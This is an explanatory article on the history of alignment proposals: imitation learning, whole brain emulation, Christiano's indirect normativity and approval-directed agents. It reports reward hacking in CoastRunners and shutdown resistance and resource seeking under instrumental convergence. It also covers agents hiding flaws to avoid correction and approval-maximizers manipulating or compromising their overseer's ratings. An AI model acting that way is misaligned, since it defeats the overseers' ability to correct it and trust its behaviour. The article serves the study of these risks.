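# Origins of human imitation as a safe alternative to optimization in AI alignment

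## The problem with maximizing a goal, and what imitating a human means

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what its builders and users intend. One family of proposals is to train a machine to act as a person would in the same situation, or at least to stay close to what a person might do, instead of giving it a goal and leaving it to find the best way to achieve it. Researchers took up this idea as a safety measure from about 2008 and worked on it most intensively between 2014 and 2017. It later became relevant to language models, whose training begins with predicting text that people wrote.

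### Maximizers and proxy objectives

The proposals responded to worries about maximizers, systems that pick whichever action scores highest on their objective. The objective can be anything a programmer can measure, such as points in a game or the distance a robot walks, but it is seldom exactly what the programmer wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the usual reason: designers leave much of their intent implicit, so the best goal they can write down is often only a rough approximation of it. This approximation is called a proxy objective.

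A poor proxy does little harm in a system that considers only a few ordinary options, because the proxy and the intended goal mostly agree on those. A system that searches widely will also find unusual options on which they disagree, and a maximizer will choose one of these if it has the highest score.

The best-known example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over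 the same three targets, timing its turns to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the score was the wrong objective for teaching the agent to finish the race.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a maximizer able to plan in the real world to do far worse than send a boat in circles, even if its goal was not sinister. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that he thought sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so shutdown rates very low on its objective, and a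 capable enough robot will act to prevent it. It also has reason to resist having its goal replaced, because its future actions would no longer serve chess, and to acquire more computers and energy, because they help with almost any task. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly, provided that nothing else it could do has a higher expected value.

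These arguments concern idealized agents, and philosophers have since examined them more formally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. The finding about preserving desires supports the part of Bostrom's thesis that matters most for correcting an agent, but not the whole thesis.

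Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to correct the boat's behavior, the first of which was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so a system that copied them would try to finish it too.

### Learning to predict what a person would do

An imitation learner is trained to act as a human would in the same situation. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the human took in it. The learner fits a policy to these pairs without using any score for success. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation.

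Write $\pi_H(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the human takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the learner assigns to it, where $\theta$ stands for the learner's adjustable parameters. With $N$ recorded pairs, behavioral cloning looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the log-loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

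If the learner gave probability 1 to what the human did, that pair adds nothing to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The loss therefore measures how unlikely the human's behavior was under the learner's predictions.

With enough data, the average settles at its expected value over the situations the human meets. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_H(a\mid s)$ then splits it into two parts:

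$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\log \pi_H(a\mid s)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_H(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

The left-hand part is the entropy of the human's behavior, which measures how unpredictable the person is and does not depend on $\theta$. The right-hand part is the KL divergence from the human policy to the learner's, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Minimizing the log-loss therefore minimizes this divergence, and a learner achieves the lowest possible loss by behaving exactly as the human does, including making the same mistakes at the same rates. Robotics researchers still describe the method in these terms, for example in *Control-Aware Command Generation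 for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026).

The direction of the divergence matters. Suppose a driver on open ground comes to a tree and passes it on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never drives straight at it. Here are two imperfect imitators of that driver:

| Learner's behavior | KL from human to learner ("forward") | KL from learner to human ("reverse") |
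|---|---|---|
| Left, right and straight ahead, one third each | 0.41 | infinite |
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over what the human does, so it is large when the learner gives little probability to something the human often does. Reverse KL averages over what the learner does, so it is large when the learner often does something the human almost never does. Behavioral cloning minimizes forward KL, and by that measure the learner that hits the tree a third of the time is the better imitator.

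The two directions differ only when the learner's copy is imperfect, since a perfect copy scores zero in both. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives an example much like the tree. Its learner could represent only a single bell curve of fixed width. The demonstrations went around both sides of an obstacle, and the learner, trained by behavioral cloning, steered down the middle and hit the obstacle. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) favors reverse KL as the safer choice for this kind of reason, but notes that the learner may lose some of the expert's variety. Reverse KL is harder to use in practice because it depends on how likely the human would have been to take each action the learner tries, and a recording contains only the actions the human took. Methods closer to the reverse direction get around this by training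 a second network to tell the learner's behavior from the human's, which makes them more complicated than cloning.

This matters most for safety when events are rare. A learner might match the human perfectly except that, once in a thousand decisions, it does something no human would do. Its forward divergence would be only about 0.001, and the log-loss would give the same small figure whether that action was harmless or catastrophic.

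### ALVINN and the compounding of small errors

Engineers used imitation long before anyone proposed it as a safeguard against maximizers. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, using a camera and a laser range finder. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes labeled with the correct steering direction, not yet from a human driver, and then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through the woods on campus. Pomerleau's follow-up about three years later, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used imitation. A person drove for about five minutes at around 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match camera images to the person's steering. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including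 on parts of the road it had not seen.

Pomerleau had already spotted the weakness in 1988. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of competent driving contains no examples of how to get back there. He shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra views in which the van seemed out of position, and corrected the steering direction for each. This works for a road, but the equivalent is much less obvious for a task with more ways of going wrong.

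*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than a human expert an imitator can do, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and offers a remedy. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and the task lasts $T$ steps with a loss of at most 1 per step. The learner's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. The first mistake could occur at any of the $T$ steps, with a chance of about $\varepsilon$ at each. That mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never met, where its training doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the learner may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task, which is up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of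 one in ten thousand and a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 100, whereas separate mistakes would add only about 0.1 in total. On some problems the excess loss does grow with the square of $T$, so a better proof cannot remove the square in general.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations, then performs the task itself. For each situation the learner reached, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken. These corrections join the original data, the learner trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss now grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a road $u$ is small, because a good driver soon recovers from a swerve. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as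 large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. This limits DAgger as a safety method, because the mistakes people fear most from powerful AI are irreversible.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the log-loss can make errors grow only in proportion to the task's length, rather than its square. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner applies one rule at every step, and that the learner can represent the expert's rule. For experts whose behavior varies, as people's does, they found that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can compound exponentially with the length of the task.

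*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a result closer to the concerns of alignment. It deals with a world that never resets, so there are no practice runs. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human what to do, so a human must be available to answer. It asks often at first and soon much less. If an event, such as a disaster, would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge.

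### Why an imitator looked safer

The case for imitation is that a better imitator gets closer to ordinary human behavior, while a better maximizer searches further for the extreme of its score and may end up with actions that nobody has ever tried. People do terrible things, but humanity has so far survived with people in charge. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the better actions a human might take, are an attempt to get some of the benefit of maximizing without going far from ordinary human behavior.

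Cohen and Hutter state the argument most plainly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A machine that took such control and then let everyone die would be a very bad imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner should be a good one. The last step is the most open to doubt. Recordings of human behavior contain few situations in which someone could seize control of the world, so good imitation elsewhere is only indirect evidence of what a learner would do there. A learner can also have a low average log-loss and still, on rare occasions, act unlike any human.

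The same reasoning suggests a limit on what imitators can do. If an exact copy of human behavior achieves the lowest possible loss, training on that loss does not reward playing better chess than the humans in the data. The human-level ceiling is the claim that a system trained only to imitate humans will not much exceed them in ability or in danger. This ceiling was a large part of imitation's appeal to the researchers who proposed it, though it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants machines to solve problems that people cannot.

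The claim that an imitator is no more capable or dangerous than the people it learned from still has to be tested. The mathematics describes a perfect imitator making one decision at a time, while a real one is imperfect, may run much faster than a person or in many copies at once, and may combine what thousands of different people knew. Danger can also increase without any increase in skill. Ten thousand fast copies of an average office worker might have no skill that the original lacks and still be able to do things that no office worker could. Researchers can test the claim about ability by comparing imitators with the people they learned from, but the claim about danger is much harder to test because it concerns situations that nobody wants to create.

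## Copying a human brain as a route to safe machine intelligence

An imitation learner is least reliable in situations its recordings don't cover. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, is a proposal to copy the brain instead of its recorded behavior. A faithful enough copy should respond to a new situation as the person would, because it would decide by the same process. From about 2008 to 2014, researchers who worried about maximizers debated whether emulations would be safer than other advanced AI, and whether anyone should try to build them first.

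### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a technical roadmap after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They separate emulation from simulation. Write $x(t)$ for the state of a brain at time $t$, $I(t)$ for what reaches it from the senses and $O(t)$ for its behavior:

$$x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A computer model has its own state and its own rules $F$ and $G$ in place of $f$ and $g$. It simulates the brain if it behaves nearly the same way given the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if $F$ also matches $f$, so that the behavior has the same internal causes. Behavioral cloning tries to match the outputs and does not constrain the internal rule. Even an emulation would drift from the original over time, because tiny differences grow in a chaotic system, and as few as three neurons can form one.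 Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the emulation would do something the person might well have done.

To copy a brain, the builders would need a list of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.

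To get the list, they would chemically preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one, probably with an electron microscope. The roadmap concentrates on methods that destroy the brain, because scanning a living one in enough detail looked much harder. The consensus at the workshop was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. For a human brain of roughly 1.4 liters, that is about $10^{21}$ image points, or a billion terabytes at one byte each.

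To turn the images into a model, software would then have to correct distortions, trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimate how strongly and how quickly each part responds. The last step is the doubtful one, because an electron microscope shows shape well but chemistry poorly. Biologists published a complete map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

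Finally, a computer would run the model together with a simulated body and surroundings.

The plan depends on the brain having what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer workings stop mattering to the larger ones. Computers have this property, so a programmer can reproduce a chip's logic without modeling its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains resemble them in this respect, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected the required level of detail to lie between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

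The roadmap also distinguishes levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behavior and learning, while an "individual" emulation keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. The safety argument relies on that person's character, so it requires an individual emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. It would be much harder to check whether a human emulation had kept the person's conscience.

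### Why an emulation looked safer

Programmers have to specify a new AI's goal, and what they write is usually only a proxy for what they want. An emulation would have the desires and scruples of the person who was scanned. Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman, she described emulations as a relatively known quantity that would share human values. She added, while showing a picture of marching soldiers, that this has its downsides.

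Because emulated minds would be familiar, people could prepare for them. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for another talk, proposes using existing psychology to choose whom to scan and designing institutions in advance to give emulations good incentives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the breadth of human ability.

An emulation could still be very productive, because it would think faster on faster hardware and its owner could make as many copies as the hardware allowed. Neither change would give it a new way of thinking, so the result would be more like a large, quick staff than an alien intellect.

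Salamon hoped that such a staff would make later AI safer. A project that led its nearest rival by four years, as she said the United States did with the atomic bomb, would have 4,000 years of working time to spend on safety if it ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed. The researchers could also watch an experimental AI more closely than people can, since computers would seem slow to them. In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. The poll is evidence of little more than opinion in a small, self-selected community.

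### What copying does to a familiar mind

A single emulation might be as safe as the person it was copied from, but there would soon be many. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked what would happen once owners could copy and delete emulations as freely as other software.

An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, then start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short job and delete the copy when the work is done. No copy would get tired or bored, and Shulman estimated that output on quick tasks might rise severalfold. The method works only if the emulations consent to deletion, or at least don't resist it. Most people presumably would resist, but some would not, perhaps because they regard an identical copy as a continuation of themselves, or because they are willing to die for a cause.

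Competition would favor emulations willing to give up their own survival. As copies multiplied, wages would fall until they barely covered hardware rent, and emulations that insisted on surviving could not pay for the computers they ran on. Shulman expected an unregulated market to fill with superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. This would happen even if every scan were perfect, because the market would still favor some people's motives over others.

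Shulman illustrates the danger with a standoff between two powers, each able to destroy the other completely but certain to lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That loss would be catastrophic for ordinary people, but a superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies once it had built new hardware, so it might be willing to strike first.

Experimenters might also improve the emulations themselves, in addition to increasing their speed and number. They could try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software to mimic drugs and brain surgery, then delete the failures and build the next generation from the best. Shulman thought that most alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but some might improve it. Salamon compared the brain to badly organized computer code, which is hard to improve piece by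 piece, and warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

Copying also has uses for safety. An owner could test one saved version exhaustively, run copies only from that exact state, and delete them before experience changed their values. Rival states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of such copies. Shulman noted that the same techniques could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state, and he recommended choosing and cultivating the first emulations with great care. His recommendation makes safety depend heavily on whoever controls the copies, and a faithful scan does not ensure that the controller is trustworthy.

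### Brain-like AI and a second transition

Emulation research might lead to brain-like AI before it leads to emulations. It needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons, and Salamon pointed out that all three would also help build brain-like AI. This AI, often called neuromorphic, would use some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain, so it would not have any particular person's motives. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote Bostrom's judgment, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that for this reason AI was fairly likely to arrive before emulation, even if emulation research went quickly.

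A group that met for two days after the 2011 Singularity Summit had reached a similar conclusion. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up the discussion, and readers debated their report on LessWrong, an online forum where much early alignment work appeared, in the thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The report put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI designed from scratch came first. Even so, the group's best guess was that nobody should speed up emulation research, mainly because it would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered these opinions.

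One commenter in the thread doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that understanding neurons helps an engineer build a mind about as much as understanding transistors does. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows one way of putting them together, and that its simpler parts would be possible to simulate before the whole. The reply makes partial success seem likely, but it doesn't show that a few simulated parts would form a capable AI.

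If emulations did come first, they would probably go on to build other kinds of AI, and faster than people could. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes this as a second transition, with risks of its own. Let $p$ be the chance that the world comes safely through the arrival of emulations, $q$ the chance that it then comes safely through the arrival of other AI, and $r$ the chance of a good outcome if that AI arrives with no emulations before it. Emulation first is the better order only if

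$$p \times q > r$$

With the workshop's figure of 0.14 for $r$, a 50 percent chance of success at each of the two steps would be an improvement, because the combined chance would be 0.25. For someone who puts $r$ at 0.5, a 70 percent chance at each step would give a combined chance of 0.49, slightly worse than going straight to AI. Enthusiasm for emulation therefore depended a good deal on pessimism about the alternatives.

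*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists several reasons to expect $q$ to be higher than $r$. The second transition should be less explosive, because fast and numerous emulations would already be at work when the new AI appeared. The AI would probably be easier to control if its overseers were closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project might also extend its lead, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

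The 4,000 years of extra research time depend on that lead. A participant in the LessWrong thread objected that careless AI developers would get emulations too, so emulation would speed up dangerous work along with safety work unless the careful group dominated the technology. The reply was that any group that dominated it would already have most of what AI could offer and could wait. The objector still thought such a group might go ahead out of plain stupidity.

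Bostrom's forecast about the order has held up so far, since highly capable language models arrived while human emulation was still hypothetical. The reason differs from the one he gave, because developers trained these models on text instead of assembling them from partial emulations of a brain.

### An emulation that exists only in a definition

Paul Christiano found a way to use the idea of emulation without building an emulation. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) used a mathematical description of a human to define what an AI should aim for. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, instead of stating the goal. In the simple version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value $U(w)$ of a possible world $w$ is how good a person would judge $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI takes the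 action with the highest expected $U$. Christiano wanted to replace the vague phrase "idealized process of reflection" with an exact definition.

His construction begins with a large body of data $D$ about one person, such as brain imaging. A person's brain can be treated as a program that produced the data, and many programs could have done so. The definition picks out the most probable one, using a rule that gives more weight to shorter programs. In simplified form, with $\ell(p)$ for the length of program $p$ in bits:

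$$H = \arg\max_{p \,\text{that produces}\, D} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

If all goes well, $H$ behaves like the person. The definition then places $H$ at a terminal connected to $T$, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed. The hypothetical person can use $T$ to create pleasant surroundings, bring in emulated colleagues and think for as long as they like. Eventually they submit a final program, and $U$ is the number it returns. The AI's goal is to make $U$ as high as possible.

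The number can depend on what the AI does because the person's program may contain a model of the AI and score its behavior. If the person decides that the AI should rebuild itself with a safer design, the program can give that a high score.

No real computer could carry out this process, but the AI would not need to run it to predict some of its results, just as people can often establish facts about a calculation without performing it. The AI might conclude, for example, that almost any decent person would give torture a low score, and avoid torture from the start.

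The plan still called for a maximizer and used the copied human only to define its objective. Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution, but as far as he knew it was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. When he presented it on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*, he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that an exact proposal would at least attract exact objections.

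Some objections to Christiano's proposal concerned the imaginary person. One reader compared the setup to kidnapping somebody and locking them in a box for life to answer a moral question, which might drive them mad or make them answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would allow a comfortable life and plenty of company. Other readers thought comfort was a danger too, since a person who could have any pleasure on demand might never finish the job. Christiano himself noted that a person who found an infinitely powerful computer at their disposal would realize they were hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. Another reader added that if the person's values turned out to be partly selfish, they might direct the AI to serve their own interests instead of those of anyone real.

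A more technical objection was that the AI might be unable to work out what its goal meant. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which the data is practically impossible to recover, and an instruction to find the data by trying every possibility. Mathematically the goal is unchanged, and people still know that it counts against torture. An AI that can't recover the data can't learn this from the definition. The raw brain data might be almost as opaque to an AI with limited computing power. Christiano answered that the AI could use humans' understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with no usable model of a human would know what to ask. The exchange shows that defining a goal exactly is different from getting a machine to act on it. An AI could make irreversible mistakes before it understood the goal, and might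 even seize resources to understand it sooner.

Another LessWrong post, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, attacked the whole approach. It objected that Christiano had formalized a way of handing the problem of human values to imaginary researchers without giving any details of how they would solve it. A reader defending Christiano accepted the description but said that nobody had a workable direct approach either. The same reader also mentioned an unsolved problem in constructing $H$, which is how to separate the person from the rest of the world in the data. The shortest program that explains the recordings might describe much more than a brain.

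Christiano's later proposals used predictions of human judgment more directly, beginning with agents that choose the action a human overseer would rate highest.

### Training on brain recordings

Full emulation requires nearly everything about a brain, and behavioral cloning uses only what the person did. The pseudonymous writer Gwern looked for something in between in a 2018 essay, *WBE and DRL: a Middle Way of Imitation Learning*, whose title abbreviates whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning. The idea is to train an ordinary neural network on recordings of people's brains as well as on their behavior. One simple way to do this is to add a second term to the log-loss $L(\theta)$ for behavioral cloning:

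$$L(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert b_i - \hat b_\theta(s_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $b_i$ is the recording of the person's brain in situation $s_i$, $\hat b_\theta(s_i)$ is the network's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the recordings count. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives plain behavioral cloning.

Brain recordings might help because two networks can both match a person's recorded actions and still act differently in new situations. If only one of them also predicts the person's brain activity, that is some reason to think it makes decisions in a more human way and will continue to do so in new situations. This evidence is weak, because a network might use one set of internal features to predict brain activity and another to choose its actions. Recordings from outside the skull also blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they reveal far less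 than the scans in the 2008 roadmap would.

Research on brain data has since grown, though mostly with other aims. Gwern's *'brain imitation learning' directory* includes work by Federer and colleagues (2019) on improving object recognition with networks that mimic the brain's statistical properties, and by May and colleagues (2025), who improved motion prediction by first training networks on spontaneous activity from the retina. These results suggest that biological recordings can improve a network's vision, but they are not evidence that a network can learn a person's moral scruples this way, which the safety argument requires.

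Some people still advocate full emulation. In May 2023, sixteen years after the workshop that led to the roadmap, Sandberg and Allison Duettmann chaired the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, again in Oxford. By late 2026 nobody had reached the roadmap's final milestone, an emulated human that people can interact with. The AI company Conjecture has used the similar phrase "cognitive emulation" for AI that reasons in humanlike steps without copying brains.

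## Agents that choose the action a human overseer would rate highest

Christiano's 2012 definition asked an imaginary person to score entire possible worlds, and it still gave a maximizer the job of raising the score. Two years later, in *Approval directed agents* (2014), he proposed asking a person to judge only what the machine should do next. He called the person Hugh and the machine Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, the human whose judgment the system follows. At each step Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give every available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

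$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\big]$$

The rating $R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is a number between 0 and 1. Hugh seldom actually gives a rating, so Arthur has to predict it, much as an imitation learner predicts what a person would do. Approval differs from imitation because Hugh can approve of an action he would never have thought of himself.

An approval-directed agent also differs from a goal-directed one. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would judge best, even if a stronger one exists.

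One reader asked how Arthur would differ from an emulation of Hugh. Christiano replied that Arthur need not simulate Hugh in detail, just as a goal-directed agent does not simulate the universe. Programmers could build a crude version with the machine learning of the time, and it would improve as its predictions improved.

### Raising the limit on ability

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do what Hugh told it to. Christiano had several reasons to think such an agent would still be useful, some of which were also ways to raise this limit.

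Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh could oversee any number of agents like Arthur while doing something else. The hypothetical Hugh could also use powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight, and spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

Hugh could also rate smaller decisions than a chess program's moves, such as its choices about which lines of play to examine. A program might make billions of these choices every second, and if each one reflected hours of thought, the system could be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano accepted that the system might then make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he regarded this as an advantage. But it weakens the case for safety, because Hugh would have approved every small step without judging the resulting decision.

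Finally, Arthur could help produce a better overseer, either by advising Hugh on his ratings or by overseeing a more powerful successor itself. Developers could start with a simple agent and an ordinary person and make both more capable together, an idea that Christiano later developed into iterated amplification. This process works only if each overseer can distinguish real improvements from apparent ones.

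### Three ways to define approval

A programmer's definition of Hugh's approval would depend on what kind of input the prediction software can handle. The easiest case is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The programmer asks it what rating Hugh would give each possible action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Switching to a wiser overseer would only require rewording the question. Christiano chose a few hours because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation.

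At the opposite extreme, the software might handle only exact statements about what a given program outputs. Approval would then need a mathematical definition. Christiano's earlier work on indirect normativity could supply one, but he hesitated to rely on it.

In the hardest case, the software can only learn from labeled examples. Arthur keeps a statistical model of its observations and of the approval each action receives at each time. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and Hugh can later enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take. Christiano would not have wanted to use this version where the stakes were high. Of the versions, it is the closest to how developers now train neural networks. He later believed it could work with networks trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to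 reduce its error.

### The bridge example

Whichever definition the programmer uses, Hugh has to scale his ratings carefully, because Arthur will often be unsure what they are. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a slightly longer route, and Hugh gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, so a fatal mistake gets the same rating as wasting a few minutes. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is 99 percent likely to be the better choice, and Arthur drives onto the bridge.

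Christiano suggested two corrections. Hugh could rate each choice by what Arthur knew when it made the choice, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how much is at stake, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. With illustrative numbers, the expected ratings are:

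| How Hugh rates | Crossing | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice in hindsight gets 1, the other gets 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Best choice given what Arthur knows gets 1, the other gets 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapse gets 0, a needless detour 0.999, the right choice 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The penalty in the bottom row has to be very small. If Hugh took off 0.05 for a needless detour, the longer route would have an expected rating of about 0.95 and Arthur would cross. The penalty has to be less than about 0.01 for a 1 percent risk, and less than about one millionth for a one-in-a-million risk. A system that learns to predict ratings from examples is unlikely to be accurate to one part in a million. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both corrections, and that this would be easier if Hugh could see what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering.

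### Mistakes that stay small and can be undone

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If the overseer is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially, the agent behaves in a half-hearted way, somebody notices, and the overseer corrects it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the problem to avoid correction, but an approval-directed agent has no such reason unless the overseer would approve of hiding it. If the agent turns out to be smarter than the overseer expected, some of its ability goes unused, but its behavior does not surprise the overseer.

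Christiano also wanted to avoid lock-in, meaning early design choices that nobody can later reverse. Builders might lock in a bad goal or a less obvious mistake, such as a faulty way of weighing infinite outcomes. An approval-directed agent needs few such commitments. In an unforeseen situation, it does what Hugh would approve of, and it can change its reasoning or even its overseer if Hugh would approve.

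The freedom to change overseers is also a weakness. One reader pointed out that a manipulator would need to deceive Hugh only once, by persuading him to hand over the role. Christiano noted that an outsider might enter false ratings in the version that learns from examples. He also considered that a faulty definition of "Hugh" might pick out some other intelligent overseer, which would have reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, to keep its influence. But he thought a faulty definition was much more likely to produce something harmless.

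### Is the agent still a maximizer?

Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, which fits the usual description of a maximizer. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement, Christiano described an agent that picks its action to "maximize" a function $V(a)$, the extent to which its human operator would consider $a$ a good action on reflection. Hugh's rating is a proxy for what is good, and a wide search for high ratings will tend to find actions that Hugh overrates.

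Christiano described the danger in another essay, *In defense of maximization*. Hugh, the human overseer, might rate an action highest because he misunderstands it so badly that he expects impossibly good results, or because it comes with an argument that exploits weaknesses in human reasoning. In an extreme case, merely displaying a proposed action might compromise Hugh's computer and seize control of the ratings. Christiano conceded that an approval-maximizer seeks out such failures.

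His first reply was that Hugh rates actions, not their consequences. The wiki notes *Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, explain why this helps. Suppose a long series of actions would end with Hugh brainwashed and delighted. Arthur gets no credit for that delight, and it will carry out the series only if every step is rated highly on its own. IssaRice points out that this protection depends on what counts as one action. A single action that launches a large computer program could contain the whole plan.

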